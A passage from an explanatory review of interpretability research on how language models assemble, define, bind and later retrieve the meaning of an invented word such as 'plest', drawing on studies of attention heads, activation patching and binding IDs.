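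The positions are also more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning it combines several vectors to form a word and may do so in more than one layer. An MLP that adds up many partly matching patterns would be retrieving and composing at once. Given an invented word, it would still produce an output, built from whatever patterns "pl" and "est" partly match.

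There is less doubt that models use the word once they have assembled it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions spelled out letter by letter. At the best layer, the researchers could read 51% to 97% of the original tokens from the hidden states. Removing the recovered words from the early layers onwards made the models' answers substantially worse, but starting the removal in later layers did little harm.

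### When there is no stored word

All these experiments depend on words the models know. Busigin and Pinter exclude even real words that naturally take several tokens, because these have no single-token state to compare with, and they leave open whether their mechanism applies to such words. "Plest" is a harder case because the model also learned no meaning for it in training.

The same basic division of labour must apply to unfamiliar words, because only attention can bring information about "pl" to the position of "est". The attention signal may also be much the same, because in the pairs that share a first fragment, the attention output hardly depended on the second fragment or on whether the model assembled the word successfully.

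In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of GPT-2's first layer without running the model on any text, and found two influences on attention. One favours nearby tokens, whatever they are. The other favours tokens that form known words together, so "iens" attends strongly to "sap", as in "sapiens". "Pl" and "est" would benefit from the first influence because they are neighbours, but perhaps not from the second, because they don't form a known word. How much this matters is unclear, since in the larger versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, the first two layers account for only about 2% of the work of assembling a word.

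Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of real words, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from real words using the hidden state at the last fragment. The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers of Llama-2-7B but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. It did even better on nonwords designed to look like plausible English, as WinoDict's words are. It misclassified "nonwith" as a word and "Unitarianism" as a nonword, which suggests that it was detecting familiarity. By the middle layers, then, the model's state at "plest" probably differs from its state at a known word.

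That needn't stop the model from learning the word. A definition could attach to any state that distinguishes "plest" from other words ending in "est" and recurs whenever the word does. The model might also leave the fragments separate and match them one by one, using heads that copy from earlier occurrences. PaLM's accuracy on WinoDict showed no clear pattern with the number of tokens in a word, which fits either possibility. Feucht and colleagues tested only known words and names, so we also don't know whether the fragments of an invented word fade. If they don't, a probe could read "pl" from the state at "est" well into the middle layers.

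Inflection can change a word's last fragment. "Plested" might split into "pl" and "ested", so the later use would end in a different token from the first mention. Capitalization can also change the split. For example, Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe to predict from layer 2 whether the model will succeed in assembling a word. Given one clear success and one clear failure, the probe scores the success higher 94% of the time. Anyone could run it on invented words, but a low score might mean either that the model had failed to combine the fragments or only that the result resembled no word the model had learned.

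### Meaning in the spelling

An unfamiliar word can suggest a meaning without a definition. English words beginning with "gl-", such as "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with light, and people use such regularities to guess the meanings of words they have never seen. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested whether language models make the same guesses. They reused two Italian experiments, each with 50 items and 60 participants. In the first, participants saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the second, participants saw an invented word and chose between two real ones.

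When both options were invented words, the five models' choices matched those of individual participants 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Only Minerva, a model trained primarily on Italian, was reliably above chance, and only with one of two prompts. The older program fastText, which builds a word's vector from all its overlapping letter sequences, matched participants 66.3% of the time. When the options were real words, four of the five models did better than chance. The highest match rate among them was 59.7%, about the same as fastText's 58.1%.

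Chen and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer hides the cues. GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian diminutive ending, but "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which preserves nothing useful. They also note that most of the models were trained mainly on English. The comparison with fastText is somewhat unfair, because the original experimenters used fastText to choose which options counted as related. People split roughly 70 to 30 on a typical item, so a model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with individuals only about 70% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind today's.

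Models do better with invented words that were designed to hint at their meanings. For *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 invented words meant to sound like their meanings, such as "looana" for movement. Czech and German speakers matched pairs of these words to their meanings correctly 66% to 73% of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 75% to 82% of the time. Part of the models' success came from word length rather than sound, since their strongest measured cue was that long words went with long translations. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 3,000 invented words made from sounds that people associate with qualities such as sharp or round. Averaged across text and audio, models beat the baseline on 68% of the qualities tested, but their pattern of scores was far from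 the human one.

Models can pick up strong cues in an invented word's form, but there is only weak evidence that they pick up the fainter cues people sense. WinoDict assigns meanings to its invented words without regard to sound, so any cue in "plest" is probably faint and as likely to mislead as to help. An experimenter can cancel it by pairing every invented word with every meaning equally often.

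## How a definition becomes an internal representation

When the model reaches the end of "plest", it has a hidden state for the word but no meaning for it. The meaning comes from the next few words, "to be scared of, or want to avoid an object". None of these words expresses the meaning alone, so the model would have to combine them to form a single vector for the whole definition.

The architecture lets a model do this in steps. In an early layer, an attention head at "avoid" could copy information from "want", and the MLP could combine the two into something like "want to stay away from". In a later layer, a head at "object" could copy that result along with information from "scared", and another MLP could combine them. The model could also leave the information at the separate words and gather it only when "plested" appears.

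### Naming a thing from its description

Most of the evidence comes from the reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "a small very thin pancake", and has to produce the word it describes, "crepe". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects. Each prompt gave example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the object's name or a listed synonym. Meta's LLaMA3-70B got 79.5% right with one example and 89.5% with 24, and further examples added little.

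Accuracy was 83.0% when GPT-3.5 had reworded the descriptions, so the model wasn't just recalling dictionary entries. The most relevant figure for a verb like "plest" is the 71.6% accuracy on 21,402 dictionary concepts that included verbs and adjectives.

The researchers also shuffled the words of each description. Accuracy fell to 77.5%, so the model makes some use of word order. But it could still name most of the objects, presumably because "pancake", "thin" and "small" suggest a crepe in any order. High accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model combines words according to the grammar. Understanding a definition of "plest" does require grammar, because the words "scared" and "object" alone don't show whether plesting something means fearing it or frightening it.

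In another test, one example paired the description the model had to name with a misleading label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it gradually switched to the object's real name. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model infers concepts from their relations to one another rather than simply looking up which word went with which description.

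This result is less encouraging for the study of new words. A description paired with a random string is very nearly a definition of an invented word, but the model ended up ignoring that pairing in favour of a word it already had. That was sensible, since the other examples showed that the task was to give ordinary names, but it means the task favours retrieving a known word over accepting a new one.

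### What the vector at the arrow contains

Xu and colleagues took the hidden state at the arrow, after the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the described object. To compare these vectors across prompts with different examples, they calculated how similar each object's vector was to every other object's. If $M^A_{ij}$ is the similarity between objects $i$ and $j$ in context $A$, the alignment of two contexts is the rank correlation between their tables of similarities:

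$$
\text{alignment}(A,B)=\rho\left(\{M^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\;\{M^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)
$$

An alignment of 1 means that all pairs of objects have the same order of similarity in both contexts. Alignment with the vectors from 120-example prompts was 0.800 for prompts with one example and 0.970 for prompts with 24. With enough examples, the relations between objects therefore hardly depended on which examples the prompt contained.

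This measure compares only the similarities within each context, so it could be high even if the vectors pointed in different directions in the two contexts. A probe trained in one context might then fail in the other. A second measure tests whether the difference between two objects' vectors points in the same direction in both contexts. It rose from 0.840 to 0.974, which makes such a mismatch unlikely here.

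It's less clear that these vectors represent meanings. The second-to-last layer comes just before the model's prediction, so the state there must largely determine the next word. Two contexts that both lead to "crepe" could have similar vectors just because the next word is the same. Consistent with this, alignment rose closely with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.976). Xu and colleagues also note that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

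The arrow also comes after the end of the definition. In an earlier study, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared vectors from the two places by assigning each object to the category, such as animals or food, whose average vector was closest. This was right about 90% of the time with vectors from the arrow, and less often with vectors from the end of the description. The arrow and the examples prompt the model to produce a name, and the model seems to do part of the identification only then. A definition of "plest" gives no such prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also state that they do not explain how models do the task or analyse how they combine words into phrases.

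### One token or many

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked for the description's content in the middle layers, using activation patching. He gave three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) descriptions of 200 objects, followed by "This object is called". He then copied hidden states from this run into a run whose description contained no information, and measured how much the log-probability of the object's name rose. In one version he copied only the state at "called", and in the other the states at all the description's tokens. The gains below are relative to copying from descriptions of unrelated objects, and a gain of 1 multiplies the name's probability by about 2.7:

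| Depth in the model | State at "called" only | States at all description tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 to 0.15 | 6.8 to 16.6 |
| 62.5% | 0.3 to 5.6 | 6.0 to 10.6 |
| 75% | 4.6 to 13.1 | 0.9 to 3.9 |

Halfway through the model, the description's tokens carry a lot of information about the name, while the last token of the prompt carries almost none. By three-quarters of the way through, most of the effect has moved to the last token.

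The large gains in the right-hand column result partly from the method. Copying every state of a description is nearly the same as copying the description, so it's bound to beat an unrelated description. When compared with the description of a closely related object, which is a fairer test, copying all the tokens at half depth gained 0.8 to 3.9, while copying "called" alone gained essentially nothing.

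For a defined word, the last token of the description has not been measured by itself. Cárdenas Piepereit copied that token only together with all the others, so his results are consistent with either a summary at the last token or content spread across the whole description. They do show that in small models a later token may not represent the described thing until well past the middle layers.

His other results suggest that the state at "called" is more than a prediction of the next word. He compared it with the model's state right after reading the object's actual name. At 75% depth, the state at "called" was usually closer to the right name's state than to those of ten other names, and this barely changed when he removed the directions most directly tied to the name's tokens.

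There is also evidence that the last token of a description can stand in for the thing described. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested models on questions containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of" some person, and replaced the hidden state at the description's last token with the one the model forms for the country's name. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the country. The replacement worked in early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) and failed in late ones. A single vector in the right place is therefore enough for much of the later computation, provided it is there early. The low accuracy without the replacement suggests that the models often didn't get a usable vector there in time.

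Nested descriptions need even more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models that had learned to answer questions like "Who is the instructor of the teacher of [person]?" At the last token, the models identified the first person in the chain in shallower layers and the later ones in deeper layers. A definition with several nested clauses might also need more layers.

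Which token collects the most information may also depend on the words in the definition. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's hidden state varied between them. The hidden states varied more for words that had little effect on the model's answers by themselves, which tend to be common or unspecific. These words therefore seem to take in more information from the words around them. "Object", the last word of the "plest" definition, is fairly unspecific, so it might be a good place for a summary. However, this is only an average tendency, and Cho and colleagues didn't test definitions.

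### How "hot dog" becomes food

Composition is easier to follow in a two-word phrase. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, traced "hot dog" through Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. Given "The hot dog was", the model continues "too spicy for the child". Given "The cold dog was", it continues "shivering in the snow". Tuomi replaced one hidden state in the first run with the corresponding state from the second, and recorded the probability of a food-related next word, which was 0.16 without any replacement:

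| Replaced state | Layer | Probability of a food word | What the continuation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 0.00 | An animal, panting |
| "dog" | 8 | 0.02 | Unclear: something children like better |
| "dog" | 20 | 0.13 | Food that is too spicy |
| "was" | 2 | 0.16 | Food that costs more than a hamburger |
| "was" | 12 | 0.06 | Food going into an oven |
| "was" | 20 | 0.00 | An animal, shivering |

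In the early layers, the reading of "hot dog" as food depends on the state at "dog". By layer 20, it depends on the state at "was", and replacing the state at "dog" has almost no effect. Replacing the state at "hot" has little effect even at layer 2, because attention has already copied the information to "dog".

Tuomi traces the intermediate steps by subtracting one run's hidden states from the other's and checking which vocabulary words the difference most resembles. At "dog", "fried" first appears in the output of the layer 4 MLP. In layer 5, an attention head at "was" gives 91% of its attention to "dog" and writes food words there. On this account, attention brings the two words together, an MLP recognises the compound, and attention passes the result on. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and MLPs play much the same roles when a model assembles single words from fragments.

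The patching supports this outline but not every detail. Replacing "dog" at layer 2 destroys the food reading two layers before the MLP is supposed to produce it. At layer 2, the state at "dog" probably records only that "hot" came before, which is what the MLP needs. Replacing "dog" at layer 8 still removes most of the food reading, so the layer 5 head can't have completed the transfer to "was", and other heads must read from "dog" later.

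Tuomi also tested what makes up the compound's meaning. He took the model's layer 20 state at "was" in the "cold dog" prompt and shifted it along directions built from lists of other nouns. Making the state more like food moved the prediction only 3% of the way from animal to food, and making it less like a pet moved it 1%. Doing both moved it 98%, while shifting the state along the temperature direction had no effect. To get from "dog" to "hot dog", the model has to remove pet-like features as well as add food-like ones, so summing the vectors for the two words would not be enough. However, this result comes from one pair of prompts in one model.

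Tuomi used probes and vocabulary readings, but no patching, in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe trained to separate foods from animals classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food in all three models, with at least 99% confidence. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a similar transfer between tokens for factual prompts. Swapping the state at the subject's token made the model answer about a different subject 90–100% of the time in early and middle layers, but only 2–4% of the time in late ones. Swaps at the final token had the opposite pattern.

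If models process definitions the same way, the early layers would combine the words of a phrase like "want to avoid" at its last word, and later tokens would then copy the result. A probe at one position could find the meaning in some layers and miss it in others, depending on the layer at which the information reaches that position.

### Words with two senses

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examines how GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B represent words with two senses, such as "mouse", which can be an animal or a device. In each model, the hidden states for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In Qwen, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle ones and 0.42 in late ones. But the next-word predictions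 the researchers read from these states grew steadily further apart.

Scott and colleagues then swapped the states between the two contexts. For words with unrelated senses, 23–34% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those of the context the state came from when the swap was in the early layers, 66–79% when it was in the middle layers, and 95–97% when it was in the late ones. They conclude that the late states still carry the distinction although they look more alike. A small distance between the late-layer states at "plested" under two definitions therefore wouldn't mean that the model had lost the difference.

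The late-layer result was expected, though. A state near the top of the model passes through only a few more layers before it becomes a prediction, so swapping the state largely swaps the prediction too. The middle-layer figures are more informative because much of the computation happens after those layers.

Some of the distances are also hard to interpret. In the example sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank". The causal mask prevents the state at "bank" from reflecting "river", so that state can't represent a riverbank in particular. Its distance from the "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the different words before "bank" in each sentence. As a control, the researchers measured pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But the sentences in each pair contain the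 same words, so a better control would put an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences.

### Known concepts and new combinations

Every object in the reverse-dictionary studies already has a name that the model could have learned in training. The model may therefore use the description to retrieve a stored concept, and the vector at the arrow could be that concept rather than one built from the words. "Hot dog" has the same problem. Nobody could work out from "hot" and "dog" that it's a sausage, so the MLP in layer 4 must be supplying something already stored in the weights. "Cold dog" does require composition, but "shivering" might follow from "cold" alone.

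For "plest", retrieval might be enough. WinoDict took the word's definition from the dictionary entry for "fear", so a model could find the concept of fear and treat "plest" as another name for it. The reverse-dictionary results therefore apply to most WinoDict words, although the models in those studies had a cue to produce a name. Those results are much less informative about a definition such as "to wear a piece of clothing for the first time", which WinoDict's small pilot included as a meaning with no English word. To learn such a meaning, the model would have to combine familiar parts into a concept it has not stored.

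Cárdenas Piepereit comes a little closer to this case by testing objects that a model could not name but could match to the right description. He tested whether a description and its paraphrase produced similar states, averaged over all the description's tokens. In Phi-3-mini, the states matched about as well for these objects as for comparable ones the model could name. In SmolLM2, they matched less well for the objects it could not name, but that difference did not hold up in further checks. So at least one model can represent a description consistently without being able to produce the name. But the objects were ordinary, so the model may well have had the concept and failed only to retrieve the word.

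*Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides the best evidence that a prompt can create structure the weights don't already contain. David and Fomin told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a new one, beginning, for example, "Wednesday, Monday". They then examined the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way up the layers. Normally these states place the days in a ring in calendar order. Under the new rule, the arrangement in the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma correlated at 0.87 with the stated order and at −0.03 with calendar order.

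Another experiment imposed a family tree on tokens with no relevant meaning by stating which token was the parent of which. The distances between the hidden states then reflected each token's level in the tree, with a correlation of about 0.9 for a small tree and 0.73 for a larger one in Gemma. Training could not have taught the model where these tokens belonged in the tree. In the weekday experiment, replacing one day's internal state with another's made the larger models answer with the day that came after the replacement in the new order, so they were using that order. Smaller models formed only a rough arrangement, and Llama-3.1-8B did not build the weekday order at all.

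At the token for the day itself, the model's internal states still followed the normal week. They followed the stated order only by the end of the sentence. The new meaning of a redefined word may therefore not appear until a few tokens after the word. This delay might not apply to "plest", because an invented word has no old meaning to displace.

David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the structure from nothing or adapts one it has stored. Models have seen many lists and family trees in training, so the only new part may be which token goes where. A definition differs from these structures because it gives one word several properties instead of relating many words to one another. The experiment shows that a model can represent and use facts that exist only in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the model merges the parts of an unfamiliar definition into one vector.

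A direct test would need phrases whose meaning the model could not have stored. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) uses 10,000 generated compounds that are not existing words, including "hemnut" and "zoodough", which a reader might take to mean dough used in a zoo. Repeating the "hot dog" patching with "zoodough" would show whether a combined meaning forms at the second word even when an MLP has no stored compound to recognise.

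## How the word is linked to its definition and looked up later

By the end of the definition, a model may store the meaning of "plest" in one vector or across several. The word "plested" comes about a dozen tokens later, and only attention heads can carry the meaning to it. They have to find the right source and copy useful information from it. Researchers have studied both steps in detail, though nearly always with names, cities and drinks instead of definitions.

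### Copying what came next

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in larger ones. If a text has already contained "the cat sat", an induction head at a later "cat" makes "sat" more likely to come next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

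1. At every position, a "previous-token head" copies in information about the token just before. The state at "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query for a position that follows "cat". The key at the first "sat" matches.
3. The head copies "sat" from there, which raises its probability as the next token.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, including ones that never occur together in normal text, so they also work when the word is invented. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads help it repeat the sequence.

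The previous-token head does the same thing in every text, while the induction head it feeds supplies what is specific to the current text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks a model's heads by how far they depart from what token types and general word statistics would predict. Three induction heads are among the top twenty, and the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom.

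For "plest", an induction head helps mainly with spelling. If the tokenizer splits the word into "pl" and "est", a head at a second "pl" will promote "est". But at the end of a second "plest", the head would promote "means", the token that followed the first "plest". Copying the hidden state at "means" wouldn't help either, because the definition comes after it. Copying the next token gives the meaning only when a one-word synonym immediately follows the word, as in some word lists.

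Olsson and colleagues suggest that in large models the same heads also match more loosely: the earlier word only has to be similar to the current one, and the predicted word only has to be similar to the one that followed the earlier word. They argue that such heads might account for most in-context learning. They consider the evidence for this strong in small models without MLPs but only correlational in large ones.

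Later work counts against the broader claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving antonyms. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing function vector heads seriously damaged the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads that did not also score highly as function vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the models.

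Neither kind of head is enough by itself to link "plest" to its meaning. A function vector might represent the task of applying a definition, but it would be the same for every defined word, so it can't carry the information that "plest" means fear.

### Copying a meaning instead of a token

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words, called concept induction heads. To find them, they gave four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the random string and the "w". In a damaged version of the prompt, different random tokens replaced the first half, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt, just before the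 second "w", inserted it at the same place in the damaged prompt, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. Because the model hasn't reached that "w" yet, a head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying the whole word.

To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with additional random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The two sets of heads barely overlap, and they attend to different tokens. Just before a repeated "windowpane", token heads attend to "window", the fragment that comes next, while concept heads attend to "ane", the last fragment, where the model has assembled the word.

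The researchers then disabled each set by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text. They tested the models on lists of ten words, which the model had to copy or convert one by one. This was the pattern in Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, or giving synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
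| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can still copy English words when either kind of head is disabled, because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a Python program as an equivalent single line. Two other models showed the same pattern as Llama-2-7B, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

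Another experiment suggests that concept heads carry a word's meaning without its language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then often produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

Heads like these could in principle carry "fear" from the definition of "plest" to its later use. But the experiments used words and names the models had already learned, and the heads still copied the next item, only in larger units. At "plested", the next item is again "means". To get the definition, a head would have to skip past "means" to "avoid" or "object", so something else has to direct it there.

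### Tags that hold a pair together

If a prompt defines both "plest", to fear, and "sparn", to support in public, the model has to keep each word with its own definition. Psychologists call this the binding problem. It hardly arises in WinoDict, where each prompt defines only one word. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models solve the problem.

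A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each name and its country a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. To answer, it looks for the country whose tag goes with Bob's. They propose that the tag is a vector added to the content:

$$
\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)
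$$

Here $e$ is the name, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ terms represent the specific name or country, and the $b$ terms are the tags, which don't depend on the name or country.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap the tags without changing anything else. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the state at one country and subtracted it from the state at the other. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

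The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with tags estimated from the capitals task itself and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. With tags from a task that used short biographies, it scored only 47%. The biographies were the only attributes several tokens long, so they are the most like definitions. The clean results for countries may therefore not apply to definitions, though the lower score doesn't show that models bind long descriptions in some other way. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model didn't use binding IDs.

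Tags fit well with the causal mask. The first "plest" can't hold the meaning, because the definition comes later, but it can hold a tag, which needs only the text so far. The tokens of the definition can then copy that tag, so the first mention can help link the word to its meaning.

### Why a tag works for a word the model has never seen

A model that had learned a separate way to bind each name, such as "Alice" or "Bob", could not bind a new word like "plest". Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see what leads them to learn tags that work for any token. In one task, the network was given two pairs of arbitrary tokens, then the first token of one pair, and had to supply the second. Li and Webb swapped the tags much as Feng and Steinhardt had, and counted how often the answer switched to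 the second token of the other pair.

The answer switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with every larger vocabulary. The rate also fell from 100% to 44% when each token could appear only as a name or only as an attribute during training. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data leads networks to learn such tags. The type of network mattered much less. A plain MLP with no attention did as well as a transformer, although it received the whole sequence at once and so was not restricted by a causal mask.

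Ordinary text is full of new names and unfamiliar pairings, so it's plausible that large language models learned general tags for the same reason. But the study's experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, and in the main task the networks reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large models.

### Following a pointer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model follows such tags. In their stories, one character fills a container with, say, beer, and another fills a different container with coffee. The model then answers a question about what a character believes is in a container. The researchers describe its procedure as a "lookback":

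1. The model tags each character, container and drink by order of mention.
2. At each drink, it stores copies of the character's and container's tags. These serve as an address, and next to them is the drink's own tag.
3. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer.
4. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's tag.
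5. The model uses that tag as a new pointer to fetch the drink itself.

An induction head passes information about a token only to the position right after it. A lookback copies a tag to two positions, one that holds the content and one where the model will need that content, and these can be far apart.

The most persuasive experiment patches the state at the final colon of the prompt in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In the original story the answer was "coffee", the drink mentioned second. Another story had new drinks and a different order, and its answer was "tea", the drink mentioned first. When the researchers copied the colon's state from that story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the state already held the answer. When they copied it from anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink mentioned in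 the original story but the answer to neither. A pointer to the first-mentioned drink explains this result. The model apparently holds the pointer for about 20 layers and retrieves the drink itself only between layers 52 and 56.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found the same kind of pointer with a simpler method. He gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and measured how the state after the question changed when the question switched from one fact to another. The average change was a vector meaning roughly "go from the first fact to the second". He then added such vectors once to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 36.2%. Random vectors almost never worked. The vectors contain no information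 about the new foods, so the model must have read them from the list.

The pointer seems to encode the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about Carol, the state was closer to the pattern for second facts in over 96% of cases in all three models.

### Position, word or answer

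A pointer to "the second fact" works well only when the list is short. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They distinguish three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer refers to a place in the list, a lexical pointer refers to the word in the question, and a reflexive pointer refers directly to the answer's earlier appearance.

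To separate them, the researchers designed pairs of prompts in which each kind leads to a different answer. In a short version, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the state at the last token from the second prompt into the first:

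| Kind of pointer | What it refers to in the second prompt | Answer it leads to in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional pointer determined most answers for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive pointers had more influence than the positional pointer, which accounted for only about 20% of answers there in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups.

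The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied state contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original. Copying the state at the same layer as before didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The state at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer that matched nothing in the original prompt.

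A formula combining all three kinds predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored only 0.44 when all the probability had to go on a single group, less than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. When it could also favour neighbouring groups, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

Which of the other two pointers matters more depends on the order within a group. A lexical pointer needs the answer's position to contain information about the word in the question, and the causal mask allows this only if that word comes first. In a normal definition the new word comes first, so the tokens of the definition can record that they belong to "plest". In "Being scared of something is known as plesting", the definition comes first, so its tokens can't record this, but even the first mention of the word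 could hold its meaning.

### How many words, and how far back

These mechanisms can handle only a limited number of pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested 30 open models, with up to 12 billion weights, on lists of names and their assigned tasks. It measured the list length at which a model's recall fell below halfway between its one-pair score and chance. The median was 3 pairs for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer ones. Size alone didn't help much, since the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million weights to 12 billion. All of these models are small and far behind today's best, which would probably handle a much longer glossary.

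Lookup also depends on distance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B could use a passage 32,000 tokens back about nine times in ten when the question repeated the passage's key word, but almost never when the question described the same thing in other words. The model handled these reworded questions fine at 1,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B behaved similarly at 128,000 tokens.

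An invented word has no familiar synonyms, so a later question can share little with its definition except the word's spelling. "Plested" might split into different fragments from "plest", and then the model would have to match a shared fragment such as "pl" or the whole words it has assembled from the fragments. This is unlikely to matter over the dozen tokens in the councilmen example, but it might in a long document that defines a term once and inflects it many pages later.

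### Three routes for "plest"

Suppose the prompt defines "plest", gives the councilmen sentence, and ends with "Who plested violence? Answer:". The answer position is the final colon, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. The definition could affect that prediction by at least three routes:

| Route | What the state at "plested" holds | Where the model reads the definition |
|---|---|---|
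| (a) Fetched meaning | The meaning | At "plested", from a summary at the end of the definition |
| (b) Pointer | A reference to the definition | At the answer position, by following the reference |
| (c) Direct reading | Nothing the answer depends on | At the answer position, from the words of the definition |

On route (a), the state at "object" combines a summary of the definition with the tag for "plest". An attention head at "plested" matches the tag and copies the summary. Later layers then process "plested" much like "feared" and can use what the model learned about fear in training.

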